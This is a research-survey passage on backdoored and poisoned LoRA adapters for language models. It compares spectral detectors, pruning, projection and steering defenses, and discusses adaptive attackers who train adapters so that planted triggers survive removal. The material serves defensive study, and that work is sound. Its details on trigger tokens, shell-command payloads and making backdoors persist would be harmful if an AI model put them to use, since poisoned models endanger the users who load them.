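Truncating an SVD usually means keeping the strongest singular directions and dropping the weakest. Suppose an update has singular values of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, and the defender drops the last two:

```
total energy    =  25 + 9 + 1 + 0.25  =  35.25
energy dropped  =           1 + 0.25  =   1.25,  or 3.5%
```

The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees that no other matrix of rank two is closer to the original. To see why, note that the outputs of a rank-two matrix all lie in a plane. If P is the projector onto that plane, the closest matrix to ΔW with outputs in the plane is PΔW, which keeps this much energy:

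```
‖PΔW‖²  =  25w₁ + 9w₂ + 1w₃ + 0.25w₄,   where wᵢ = ‖Puᵢ‖²
```

Each wᵢ is the share of the output direction uᵢ that lies in the plane. No share can exceed 1, and the shares sum to at most 2 because the plane has two dimensions. The energy is therefore greatest when w₁ and w₂ are both 1, that is, when the plane keeps the two strongest directions.

The theorem concerns the size of the weight changes, not their effect on the model. This truncation would leave a backdoor in the strongest direction intact and remove one in the weakest direction, even if the weakest direction had a large effect on triggered prompts. For example, an input with 20 units along v₄ and 1 unit along v₁ produces an output with 10 units along u₄ and only 5 along u₁.

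Ordinary truncation removes a backdoor only if the backdoor occupies weak directions. This might seem likely, since poisoned examples often make up only a few percent of the training data.

### Where backdoors appear in the spectrum

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that a backdoor should stand out in an update's singular values, because a simple rule that links a trigger to a fixed response can dominate the update. For each of three model families, they trained 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters to calibrate their detector, and another 50 of each kind to test it. The poisoned adapters responded to the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and 1% to 5% of their training examples were poisoned.

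For the update with singular values 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, the detector's five statistics are:

```
strongest singular value    5
norm                        √35.25 ≈ 5.9
share of the strongest      5 / (5 + 3 + 1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.53
entropy                     1.09  (0 for one direction, 1.39 for four equal ones)
kurtosis                    computed from the entries of ΔW; high if a few are extreme
```

The next table gives the AUC for each statistic when used alone to separate poisoned from benign adapters. The AUC is the probability that a statistic ranks a random poisoned adapter and a random benign one in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

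| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the strongest | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The size of an update was a poor indicator of whether it was poisoned. How its energy was distributed was a better one, although the best statistic differed from model to model. The detector achieved perfect accuracy by combining all 20 numbers (five for each of four attention matrices). The test adapters were trained with the same recipe as the calibration set, and the researchers assume that the attacker does not know about the detector.

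A detector like this can flag an adapter without showing which direction holds the backdoor. For one matrix in the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked more closely. They listed the 20 tokens that the output of the strongest singular direction would promote most, and searched the list for tokens from the planted response, such as "HACK". If the list contained none, they recorded a rank of 21:

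| Poisoned share of training data | Average rank of the first such token |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

With heavier poisoning, the planted response appeared more clearly in the strongest direction, which ordinary truncation always keeps. At 1% poisoning, it was rarely visible there. When it wasn't visible, the backdoor may have been in weaker directions, or the strongest direction may have carried it in a form that doesn't correspond to single tokens.

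Layer position mattered more than adapter rank. On a combined score from 0 to 1, poisoned and benign adapters differed by 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27, but by only 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9. At layer 21, the difference stayed between 0.61 and 0.79 as rank varied from 8 to 32. The larger differences in later layers agree with the finding that trigger-difference projection works best in the last third of the layers.

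Simple norm statistics perfectly separated poisoned from benign adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, which contradicts the result on size. The two studies used different adapters, so the norm may reflect how each group was trained more than anything common to all backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization* also considers the ratio of B's norm to A's. An attacker can set this ratio at will, since doubling B and halving A quadruples it without changing the update.

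### Harmful training without a trigger

The changes that make a model stop refusing are no easier to locate by singular value than a backdoor is. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from ordinary training, and most of the others came from direct preference optimization with reversed preferences, which taught the model to favor either harmful or unhelpful answers.

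A classifier trained on features of the singular values and directions separated altered adapters from ordinary ones without error, though the test set contained only 11. It relied mainly on how closely an update's output directions matched those of an average ordinary adapter. Features that measured this match had about 10 times the weight of features describing the shape of the spectrum and 30 times that of features describing its size.

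An earlier pilot in the same study shows that an adapter's size and shape can mislead. After 600 training steps toward harmful answers, the norm and other summary statistics were within 4% of the average for ordinary adapters, although the model's behavior had diverged the most. Truncation selects components only by their singular values, so it ignores the most informative feature in this study.

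The classifier's scores also roughly predicted behavior. Across 24 adapters, their rank correlation with the share of harmful requests answered was 0.72. This mostly reflects the difference between ordinary adapters, which scored close to 0, and altered ones, which scored close to 1. Adapters trained to favor harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 15.3% for those trained to favor unhelpful answers and 11.2% for ordinary adapters.

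Paul also built adapters without training, by writing a steering vector directly into the LoRA matrices. The classifier rated all of them healthier than every adapter trained with reversed preferences, an AUC of 0.00. These adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so they may not represent a working attack well. Still, the result shows the risk of judging an adapter by the typical spectrum of one training method.

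### Cutting the strongest direction instead

Fu and Gao test a baseline called "SVD truncation" that removes the strongest singular directions and keeps the weak ones, the opposite of ordinary truncation. On their poisoned 0.5-billion-parameter model, removing one direction from every module lowered the ASR on 240 queries from 60.4% to 0%.

We would expect this if the backdoor depends on a direction close to the strongest one, as the trigger-difference measurements on the same adapter suggest. Fu and Gao did not test ordinary truncation, but it would probably have failed here because it would have kept that direction.

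The strongest direction is not always enough, however. On Spark-X2.6-4B, removing the main trigger-difference direction left the exact trigger working every time. Fu and Gao then tried multiplying the whole of B by a constant:

| Scale of B | ASR, exact trigger |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% |

They conclude that the backdoor in this model is spread redundantly over all eight ranks. The scaling test doesn't quite prove this, because it weakens every direction equally and so cannot show where the backdoor is. A strong backdoor confined to two or three directions could also survive both the projection and a mild reduction in scale. Removing the directions one after another, and then in groups, would help distinguish the two cases.

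### Deleting rank components

Backdoor pruning methods were originally designed for the neurons of ordinary networks. Fu and Gao apply two of them to rank components. A passes r numbers to B, one for each component, and each number serves as that component's activation.

Their version of Fine-Pruning, a method from 2018, deletes the components with the lowest activation on clean prompts, since these may respond only to the trigger. Their version of Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) deletes the components whose activation changes most when the trigger appears, so it requires prompts that contain the trigger.

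Suppose an adapter has two components with these activations:

```
                         Clean prompt    With trigger
Backdoor A:
  component 1                4.0             4.1
  component 2                0.1             3.0

Backdoor B:
  component 1                4.0             9.0
  component 2                0.5             0.6
```

For backdoor A, Fine-Pruning and the ANP-style method both delete component 2, which is nearly inactive until the trigger appears. For backdoor B, the trigger acts through component 1, but Fine-Pruning still deletes component 2. The ANP-style method correctly deletes component 1, but that component is also the most active on clean prompts, so deleting it may also remove much of the adapter's skill.

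### The same update can give different results

Rank components depend on how the author factored the update, so the result of pruning does too. Take an update equal to the identity matrix, written in two ways:

```
B = [ 1  0 ]    A = [ 1  0 ]    delete component 2:   [ 1  0 ]
    [ 0  1 ]        [ 0  1 ]                          [ 0  0 ]

B = [ 0.71  −0.71 ]    A = [  0.71  0.71 ]    delete component 2:   [ 0.5  0.5 ]
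    [ 0.71   0.71 ]        [ −0.71  0.71 ]                          [ 0.5  0.5 ]
```

The second pair of factors is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees. Both pairs multiply to the identity, so the model behaves identically with either file until the defender prunes it. More generally, (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix G, so every update of rank two or more has infinitely many sets of rank components.

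Rescaling alone can make Fine-Pruning's activation measure misleading. If the adapter's author divides one row of A by 100 and multiplies the matching column of B by 100, the component's activation becomes 100 times smaller, but its contribution to the output stays the same. Fu and Gao also tested versions of both methods that weight each component by the norm of its column in B. Rescaling doesn't change the weighted activation because the two changes cancel, but rotations still can.

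A defender can solve the problem by refactoring the update before pruning. This doesn't require an SVD of the full matrix. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a standard shortcut to compute singular values, and the same steps give new factors:

```
B = Q_B R_B,   Aᵀ = Q_A R_A          QR decompositions; each R is r × r
R_B R_Aᵀ = P Σ Sᵀ                    SVD of an r × r matrix
new B = Q_B P √Σ,   new A = √Σ Sᵀ Q_Aᵀ
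```

For a rank-8 adapter, computing the SVD reduces to the SVD of an 8 × 8 matrix, however wide the layer is. Afterward, each rank component is a singular direction, and the adapter author's choice of factors no longer matters unless some singular values are equal, in which case the SVD is not unique. The defender can use activations to decide which singular directions to delete, instead of relying on their singular values alone.

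### How many components must go?

Fu and Gao compared the methods on the poisoned 0.5B adapter, which has eight rank components per module. They first deleted a single piece from each module, and then looked for the smallest number of components that would stop the backdoor:

| Pieces deleted per module | ASR, 240 queries | ASR, 1,000 queries | Reduction in B's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 70.3% | – |
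| 1 component, lowest activation | 49.2% | – | 6.3% |
| 1 component, most sensitive to the trigger | 28.7% | – | 6.5% |
| 1 singular direction, the strongest | 0% | – | 35.6% |
| 1 trigger-difference direction | 0% | 0% | 19.0% |
| 2 components at random | 5.4% | – | 13.4% |
| 2 components, most sensitive to the trigger | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| 4 components, lowest activation | 0% | 0.1% | 29.2% |

Fu and Gao say that deleting one component fails because the backdoor is spread over several. But comparing that deletion with trigger-difference projection is uneven, because the two remove different amounts of B. The norm reductions from deleting one, two and four components correspond to about 12%, 25% and 50% of B's energy, or almost exactly one, two and four eighths, while trigger-difference projection removes about 35%. Of the methods that stop this backdoor, deleting the two most trigger-sensitive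 components removes the least of B.

The same arithmetic shows that the components have nearly equal energy, so a defender could not have identified the harmful ones by their energy. Choosing them by trigger sensitivity helped only a little in this adapter. Removing the random pair left 13 successful queries out of 240, and removing the chosen pair left none. A less fragile backdoor would give a clearer test of the selection rule.

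In practice, it is hard to know how many components to delete. Fu and Gao arrived at two and four by testing each pruned adapter on triggered prompts, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. These numbers also don't carry over between adapters. On another poisoned adapter, trained to begin its answers with a fixed heading, deleting the two most trigger-sensitive components lowered the ASR from 25% to 4.6% instead of zero. Fu and Gao therefore think the main advantage of their projection is that it always uses one direction, not the size of its edit.

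The pruned adapters also did worse than no adapter at all on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts reference answers better. Fu and Gao measured a perplexity of 24.59 for the base model. With the adapter attached, it was 31.17 after they cut the strongest singular direction, 26.87 after they deleted the two most trigger-sensitive components, and 26.49 after they deleted the four least active ones.

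### A harder test on larger models

Pruning did much worse in the experiments of Huo and colleagues, who trained adapters on school mathematics with 5% poisoned examples. Their five backdoors unlock harmful answers in response to different kinds of trigger, including a fixed word, a combination of triggers and a particular context. The table shows the average ASR over all five:

| Defense | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
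|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.77% | 73.74% | 78.18% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 78.38% | 72.73% | 78.59% |
| Fine-Pruning | 80.20% | 74.95% | 75.76% |
| CROW | 74.55% | 71.72% | 78.59% |
| LoRA-Patch | 38.97% | 40.20% | 50.11% |

On Llama-3-8B, Fine-Pruning left all five backdoors slightly more effective. The published rates fit a test of 99 prompts per attack, which would make the average increase equal to 17 more harmful answers out of 495. That increase could be chance, but there is no sign that pruning helped. CROW, which uses clean data to regularize the model, and fine-tuning on clean data also left average attack success rates above 70%, so these backdoors were hard to remove with several standard methods.

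The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Fu and Gao | Huo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion |
| Adapter rank | 8 | 32 |
| Legitimate task | Technical instructions | School mathematics |
| Effect of the trigger | Prints a fixed command | Unlocks harmful answers |
| Source cited for the pruning method | The 2018 paper on Fine-Pruning | Sun and colleagues, 2024 |

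The name "Fine-Pruning" may therefore refer to two different algorithms. The amount of pruning probably differed too. In Huo and colleagues' test, average math accuracy fell by less than two points on every model, which suggests light pruning, whereas Fu and Gao had to delete half of the rank components before the backdoor stopped working.

The kind of backdoor may matter as much. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers could tolerate more damage to the adapter than one that prints a particular command, because it only has to prevent the refusal and the base model can write the rest. An adapter that prints a command has to supply nearly every token, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. This remains a guess, because nobody has yet tested the same pruning method on both kinds in the same model.

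### How LoRA-Patch differs from pruning

LoRA-Patch, Huo and colleagues' own method, steers the running model instead of deleting anything. For each of the last eight layers, the defender averages the model's internal state over some harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones. This gives a refusal direction, which the defender computes once for the base model and once with the adapter attached:

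```
b  =  refusal direction of the base model, scaled to length one
c  =  refusal direction with the adapter, scaled to length one
o  =  c − (c·b) b, scaled to length one
state  ←  state + 1.1 b + 0.6 o
```

For example, if b = (1, 0) and c = (0.8, 0.6), then o = (0, 1), and the software adds (1.1, 0.6) to the state. This vector points mainly along the base model's refusal direction but leans toward the adapted model's. The software adds it on every prompt, including harmless ones. Even so, the average math accuracy on Llama-3-8B fell only from 72.3% to 70.3%.

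The method requires choosing the layers carefully. With one of the backdoors, steering the middle layers brought both the ASR and the math accuracy to 0%, while steering all layers gave an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 0%. A model that cannot solve a single problem is probably writing nonsense, so we can learn little about the backdoor from either ASR. The benefit also varied with the adapter's task. For adapters trained on common-sense questions, LoRA-Patch lowered the average ASR on Mistral-7B only from 78.6% to 71.1%.

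Fu and Gao's weight edit, "LoRA-Patch", removes the trigger-difference direction from B and strengthens B's output along the main direction for clean prompts. After the edit, the attack success rate was 0% on 240 queries and 0.1% on 1,000, no better than with their projection alone.

### Deleting whole layers

SPLoRA (Safe Pruning LoRA) prunes more coarsely, deleting the adapter's entire update in each layer where the adapter appears to weaken safety. Those layers return to the base model's weights, and the other layers keep their updates unchanged. How the adapter's author factored the update into B and A doesn't affect the deletion, because the whole product is removed.

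This is similar to Safe LoRA with the matrix C set to zero, although the two methods select layers differently. SPLoRA left most of the harm in place in the comparison with CSULoRA, but that comparison tested only a general loss of refusals, so it doesn't show what SPLoRA does to a hidden trigger. A score based on safety may also miss the layers that hold a backdoor unrelated to refusals.

Whether an edit removes a backdoor could depend on which layers are edited. Trigger-difference projection stopped Fu and Gao's backdoor when they edited only the last eight layers, but made it more active when they edited only the first eight. They attribute this to early-layer edits disturbing the model's normal instruction following while leaving intact the later layers that produce the planted command. Deleting the entire update in early layers is a larger change of the same kind, so a defender who picked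 the wrong layers could lose some of the adapter's skill and make the backdoor more active.

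## What does sanitizing cost the adapter's legitimate skill?

An adapter usually has more capacity than its task needs, and researchers have deleted three quarters of a finished adapter with little loss of accuracy. This kind of compression removes the parts that contribute least to the task, but several backdoor defenses remove the direction that contributes most, so a defender can't assume that deleting whatever looks suspicious is safe. When Fu and Gao applied their projection to an adapter with no backdoor, it erased about three quarters of the style the adapter had learned.

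### How much of a benign adapter is surplus

Kumaravelu, Gupta and Srijith (2026), in *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA*, introduce PARA, which compresses a finished adapter without using any data. It computes the singular values of every update, pools them across all layers, and keeps only the largest. Suppose an adapter has two updates, and the user wants to keep a quarter of their singular directions:

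```
update 1:   5,   3,   1,   0.5      keep 5 and 3
update 2:   0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1      keep none
```

The first update keeps two directions and the second keeps none. This preserves 34 of the 36.1 units of energy, whereas keeping the strongest direction of each update would preserve only 25.6. Pooling also gave better test scores. On MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases, accuracy was 86.8% with pooling and 83.2% with the same rank in every layer.

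In their main experiments, Kumaravelu and colleagues cut adapters from rank 16 to an average rank of 4. They compared the results with ordinary LoRA adapters, which they apparently trained at the smaller size from the start:

| Task | Model | Trained small | Cut from rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 7 datasets | SigLIP2 Base | 84.3% | 88.8% |
| Language understanding, average | RoBERTa Base | 85.6% | 86.5% |
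| Common-sense questions, 8 tests | Gemma-3-4B | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Gemma-3-4B | 77.5% | 78.2% |

Training a large adapter and cutting it worked better than training a small one. The table doesn't show how much performance was lost by cutting, because it has no scores for the uncut adapters or the base models. But Kumaravelu and colleagues report that removing 75% to 90% of the parameters usually lowered accuracy by less than 1%. On a dataset of car photographs, accuracy held steady until the cuts became severe, and lightly cut adapters did slightly better than the original.

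They also deleted the car adapter's directions in reverse order, strongest first, and accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. This is closer to what a defender does when cutting the strongest singular direction to stop a backdoor. The number of directions removed is therefore a poor guide to the damage. In the first update above, deleting the strongest direction removes a quarter of the rank but 71% of the energy.

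PrunedLoRA, the method that Yu, Xie and colleagues describe in *Train Large, Deploy Compact* (2026), deletes rank components while training is still running. At each pruning step, it estimates how much a deletion would change the training loss:

```
change in loss  ≈  ⟨G, δ⟩ + ½ tr(δ H δᵀ),   where   H = GᵀG
```

Here δ is the change in B, G is the gradient of the loss with respect to B, and H is a rough estimate of the loss's curvature. A similar expression covers A. PrunedLoRA deletes the components with the lowest estimated cost, adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, and continues training. These are some of the results on Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs:

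| Adapter | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.34% | 34.21% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65.27% | 39.23% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 69.21% | 42.88% |
| PrunedLoRA, rank 64 cut to 8 | 69.02% | 42.32% |
| PrunedLoRA, rank 512 cut to 64 | 74.88% | 48.31% |

This table includes the base model, so we can estimate the share of gain kept. The adapter cut to rank 8 achieved 99% of ordinary rank-64 LoRA's gain in mathematics and 94% in code, with one eighth of the components. The two adapters come from separate training runs, so this is not a strict before-and-after comparison. A defender who downloads a finished adapter also can't reproduce the result, because PrunedLoRA needs the training data and lets the adapter recover after each cut.

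### Changing the strengths without deleting anything

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, keep every singular direction and change only its strength. Using 128 calibration examples, they measure how the loss would respond if a direction became slightly stronger. One version of the method then weakens directions that raise the loss and strengthens those that lower it:

```
g  = uᵀ G v                  G is the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW
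σ′ = σ · exp(−η g)           η sets the size of the step
```

For example, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 and a step size of 1, singular values of 3 and 1 become 1.82 and 1.65. Spectral Surgery then rescales them to 2.10 and 1.90 to restore their original sum of 4. The two directions now have almost equal influence.

Tian and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each task and edited two matrices per layer, which meant changing only about 1,000 numbers per adapter. As a control, they also strengthened some directions and weakened others at random:

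| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Random | Guided | Qwen3-8B: original | Random | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 65.7% | 66.1% | 61.4% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Code | 48.8% | 48.8% | 47.6% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 51.2% |
| Formatting instructions | 30.5% | 30.6% | 22.3% | 59.0% | 59.7% | 17.3% |
| Common-sense questions | 74.0% | 74.3% | 78.4% | 85.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |

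The random edits never changed a score by more than 0.7 points. The guided edits raised one score by 4.4 points but lowered five of the eight, and on Qwen they removed most of the model's ability to follow formatting instructions. Without the rescaling step, the score for following these instructions fell to 1.7%. Tian and colleagues suggest that lowering the loss on the calibration examples can conflict with obeying strict constraints. A milder version of the method, which ignores the sign of the gradient, avoided the collapse and scored 55.2%.

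An adapter can therefore tolerate many arbitrary changes and still be very sensitive to changes in the directions that most affect its output. A backdoor defense may well target those directions, since the backdoor has to affect the output too.

All three methods select edits to preserve or improve task performance, not to remove harmful behavior, and the scores above measure only task performance. PARA would keep a backdoor that occupies a strong direction. PrunedLoRA might keep one too, because the components that produce the planted reply also lower the training loss if the training data contains poisoned examples. The results show that adapters have surplus capacity, but they don't show that a backdoor would be located there.

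### Projection on an adapter with nothing to remove

Fu and Gao trained a clean adapter to answer technical requests with short commands, then ran the trigger-difference projection on it as if it were suspect, using polite phrases to find the direction in each module. The average length of a reply shows how much of the learned style survived:

| Model | Average reply |
|---|---|
| Base model | 140.8 characters |
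| With the clean adapter | 56.0 characters |
| With the adapter after projection | 119.2 characters |

The adapter had shortened replies by 84.8 characters. Projection lengthened them by 63.2 characters, so the adapter kept about 25% of its learned brevity. Reply length is only a proxy for the skill because it doesn't show whether the commands still worked.

The projection removed 23.16% of the norm of the clean adapter's B matrix, or 41% of its energy, more than it removed from the poisoned adapter of the same model (19% and 35%). The size of the edit therefore could not show that this adapter was harmless. The method finds a dominant direction in any adapter, and in a clean one that direction contributes to the task it was trained for.

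### When the backdoor and the task compete for the same words

Fu and Gao also built an adapter whose legitimate task was closely tied to its backdoor. It began ordinary answers with the heading "[Technical Solution]", and the trigger replaced this with "[Malicious Shell]". They tested whether the correct heading appeared in the answers to 50 new instructions:

| Edit | Correct heading | Perplexity | ASR, 240 queries |
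|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.17 | 25.0% |
| Projection, 1 direction | 86% | 12.88 | 0% |
| Fine-Pruning, 4 components | 94% | 12.08 | 0% |
| ANP-style pruning, 2 components | 98% | 10.47 | 4.6% |
| B set to zero | 0% | 24.59 | 0% |

The model never produced the heading without the adapter, so the percentage of correct headings is also the share of the adapter's gain that was kept. Projection left 43 correct headings and Fine-Pruning left 47, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.318 by Fisher's exact test). The original adapter produced 50, and the same test gives p of about 0.01 for the drop from 50 to 43, so projection very probably caused some damage.

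The comparison also gives pruning an advantage, because Fu and Gao again used triggered prompts to choose how many components to delete but limited the projection to one direction in advance.

The paper attributes the damage to direct competition between the legitimate and malicious headings. The main trigger-difference direction held 86% of the variation in the adapter's response and overlapped with the direction for the legitimate heading, so removing the switch to the malicious heading also weakened the legitimate one.

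On another adapter, the share of answers with a required three-part structure rose from 50.0% to 91.7% after projection. The base model scored 83.3%, so the result shows that projection removed some damage the adapter had done. It doesn't show that projection keeps a skill, because the original adapter had no gain on this test to preserve.

### Why perplexity is weak evidence of preserved skill

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a set of reference answers:

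```
perplexity = exp( −average log-probability of each reference token )
```

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On the standard poisoned adapter, Fu and Gao measured a perplexity of 23.33 after projection, the best of the defenses they compared. Setting B to zero, which removes the adapter's effect, gave 24.59. The sanitized adapter therefore made each reference token only about 5% more likely than it was without the adapter.

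Their comparison doesn't give the original adapter's perplexity, so we can't calculate how much of its gain survived projection. For a rough comparison, an adapter they trained on 1,000 clean examples scored 6.12, apparently on the same references. On a logarithmic scale, the projected adapter achieved only about 4% of that adapter's improvement over the base model. This shows that 23.33 is a poor score for a working adapter, but not that projection destroyed 96% of the poisoned adapter's skill, since it may never have been as good as the clean one.

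Much larger cuts also barely raised perplexity. Fu and Gao removed one output direction and one input direction from each module, then repeated this until they had removed six of each. The reduction in B's norm grew from 19% to 67%, but perplexity rose only from 23.56 to 24.06. Either the first cut had already removed nearly everything that helped predict these references, or perplexity is too insensitive to show the loss.

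Perplexity was misleading for the clean adapter with short replies. Fu and Gao measured it on long, generic reference answers, which the adapter's training had made less likely. Projection lowered perplexity from 75.53 to 40.67, slightly below the base model's 43.73, so the adapter appeared to improve even though it had lost most of its brevity.

The defenses' ranking by perplexity depends on the adapter. On the standard poisoned adapter, projection had a lower perplexity than ANP-style pruning (23.33 against 26.87), but on the adapter with the fixed heading, its perplexity was higher (12.88 against 10.47). Fu and Gao conclude that perplexity can't replace a test of the task itself.

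### The missing row in the multiple-choice test

Another piece of evidence for preserved ability is that a sanitized model and the base model did about equally well on 300 multiple-choice questions. The original adapter is the more useful comparison:

| Model | Arithmetic | Logic | Code | All 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32% | 36% | 48% | 38.7% |
| With the original poisoned adapter | 34% | 41% | 49% | 41.3% |
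| With the adapter after projection | 34% | 32% | 49% | 38.3% |

The adapter answered eight more questions correctly than the base model before projection and one fewer than the base model afterward. Taken at face value, projection kept −12.5% of the gain. But the original gain was well within the range of chance (p = 0.35), so this test can't show whether projection preserved anything. The adapter also wasn't meant to improve general reasoning.

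The base and sanitized models had similar total scores, but on 39 questions one was right and the other wrong. These differences almost canceled out. Fu and Gao's statistical test found no difference in overall accuracy (p = 1.00), but it doesn't show that the two models behave alike.

### What a proper test would measure

A convincing test would use the task the adapter was built for, and score the base model, the original adapter and the sanitized adapter on the same prompts. The original adapter would need to clearly outperform the base model, since otherwise the measured share of the gain that survives sanitizing is mostly noise. The test of CSULoRA on formatting instructions met these conditions, so it could show that the correction kept only 60% of the gain on Llama.

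The test should include clean adapters as well as poisoned ones. Sanitizing a poisoned adapter can raise its score by repairing damage from the poisoning, and this can hide a loss of legitimate skill. A clean adapter has no such damage, so any lasting drop in its score comes from the edit.

The evaluation also needs enough prompts. With 43 correct headings out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 93%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 86% and 94%, a researcher would need about 220 prompts per method, assuming independent samples. Testing both methods on the same prompts and comparing the paired answers could reduce that number.

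Researchers should compare defenses at similar levels of remaining harm, because a weaker edit will often look better when only skill is measured. ANP-style pruning kept more of the headings than projection did, but it also left the backdoor working on 4.6% of queries.

### Overlap between the backdoor and clean behavior

Sanitizing damages legitimate skill because the main trigger and clean directions overlap heavily, which is also why NEEDLE fails on adapters. In the standard poisoned adapter, their squared cosine averaged 0.547, or an angle of about 42°. It was above 0.25 in 126 of the 165 modules that Fu and Gao could measure.

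Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small space. Two random directions in eight dimensions have an average squared cosine of 0.125, compared with about 0.001 in the 896 dimensions of a typical layer in this model. But the measured overlap is more than four times the eight-dimensional average, probably because clean outputs also pass through B, which pulls them toward the same strong direction as the response to a trigger.

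The overlap forces a choice between removing the backdoor and preserving the normal output. If S is the squared cosine, the energy left along each direction is:

```
                                   clean direction     trigger direction

Project out the trigger            1 − S = 45%         0%
Shield the clean direction first   100%                S = 55%
```

The adapter version of NEEDLE takes the second option, and the attack still succeeded on 27.5% of the 240 queries. In a separate test, the backdoor still worked on 7 of 12 prompts. With less overlap, the same method would have removed more of the backdoor without harming the main clean direction.

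These percentages describe single directions, and the adapter's skill can use other directions too. Average overlap alone does not predict the damage either. The adapter with the fixed heading had a lower average overlap (0.469), yet projection still caused a measurable loss. The damage depends on whether the task relies on the shared part, which a cosine does not measure.

A defender might preserve more of the adapter's skill by editing fewer layers. Projecting only the last eight layers stopped the backdoor in the standard poisoned adapter and removed 17% of B's energy instead of 34%. Fu and Gao did not test whether this preserved more of the skill, and the best layers to edit may differ in other models.

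### Screening before editing

Fu and Gao recommend screening adapters first and applying the projection only to those that look suspicious, because it can't distinguish a useful direction from a harmful one.

Suppose a hub has 1,000 adapters, of which 10 are poisoned. Projecting all of them would put the skills of 990 clean adapters at risk. A screen that caught nine of the ten poisoned adapters and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would send only about 59 adapters for editing, but the tenth poisoned adapter would go unedited.

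Fu and Gao suggest testing an adapter's behavior with a range of prompts and examining its internal activity, for instance by looking for unusual spikes in the values passed from A to B. A classifier that reads only the weights could serve the same purpose. Behavioral tests alone are not enough, because the trigger might not appear in any of the prompts.

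## What happens when the attacker expects the defense?

An adaptive attacker knows which defense a user is likely to run and builds the adapter to survive it. Fu and Gao tried several such attacks on trigger-difference projection, and none succeeded. But the projection failed on one model even without an adaptive attack, and it only partly worked against a trigger based on sentence structure. There seem to be no published adaptive tests of Safe LoRA or CSULoRA.

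### What the attacker knows

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists persistence among attackers' usual aims, meaning that they want the malicious behavior to survive further fine-tuning, merging and safety repairs.

The attacker has probably read the paper that describes the defense, and can download the base model. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA also need a second checkpoint, but if the defender can get it, the attacker usually can too. The attacker can then run the defense on the adapter before publishing it and see what survives. With CSULoRA, which has no threshold to choose and uses no prompts, the result will be almost exactly the file that the user loads. (CSULoRA finds its subspace with a randomized approximation, so there may be small numerical differences.)

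Trigger-difference projection gives the defender more freedom to choose instructions and phrases the attacker doesn't know, but keeping them secret helps little. Almost any phrase leads to nearly the same direction, so the attacker can predict the edit without knowing the defender's phrases, just as the defender can make it without knowing the trigger.

The defender has the advantage of moving second. Once a user has downloaded an adapter, the attacker can't change that copy to evade a defense published later. The attacker also can't be sure which of several defenses the user will choose.

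### What each defense takes for granted

Each family of defenses relies on an assumption about where the harm is, and an adaptive attacker will try to make that assumption false:

| Defense | What has to be true | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, CSULoRA | Harmful changes lie mostly outside the safety-aligned subspace | The harm uses the same directions as safety training |
| Trigger-difference projection, cutting the strongest singular direction | The backdoor depends on one dominant direction in each module | Several directions can each carry the backdoor |
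| Deleting rank components or layers | The backdoor sits in a few pieces that the task can spare | Every piece carries part of it, or the task needs the same pieces |

The first assumption is doubtful even without an attacker. In Ponkshe and colleagues' test on Llama-2, the strongest alignment directions preserved harm better than random directions did. An attacker who stayed inside the subspace might therefore lose little of the harmful effect.

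The attacker partly controls whether the third assumption holds, because the attacker chooses the rank components. Refactoring the update undoes that choice, but it doesn't help if the backdoor actually uses every direction.

The second assumption is the one that researchers have tested most directly.

### Training an adapter against the projection

Fu and Gao first tried to overload their defense. If each trigger and each payload needed its own direction, removing one direction could not stop them all. They trained an adapter with five triggers and five payloads, and another with only two unrelated payloads, a shell command and a paragraph of commercial phishing text in Chinese.

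They also trained an adapter while periodically removing its strongest trigger direction, so that the backdoor would have to learn to work without it. Finally, they tried a more aggressive schedule of removals, and an adapter with ten conflicting targets. These are the results before and after the defender removes one direction from each module:

| Adapter | Exact triggers, before | 240 queries, before | After | Reduction in B's norm |
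|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five triggers, five payloads | – | 62.9% | 0% | 21.6% |
| Two unrelated payloads | 75% and 100% | – | 0% and 0% | 21.5% |
| Periodic removal during training | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 12.3% |
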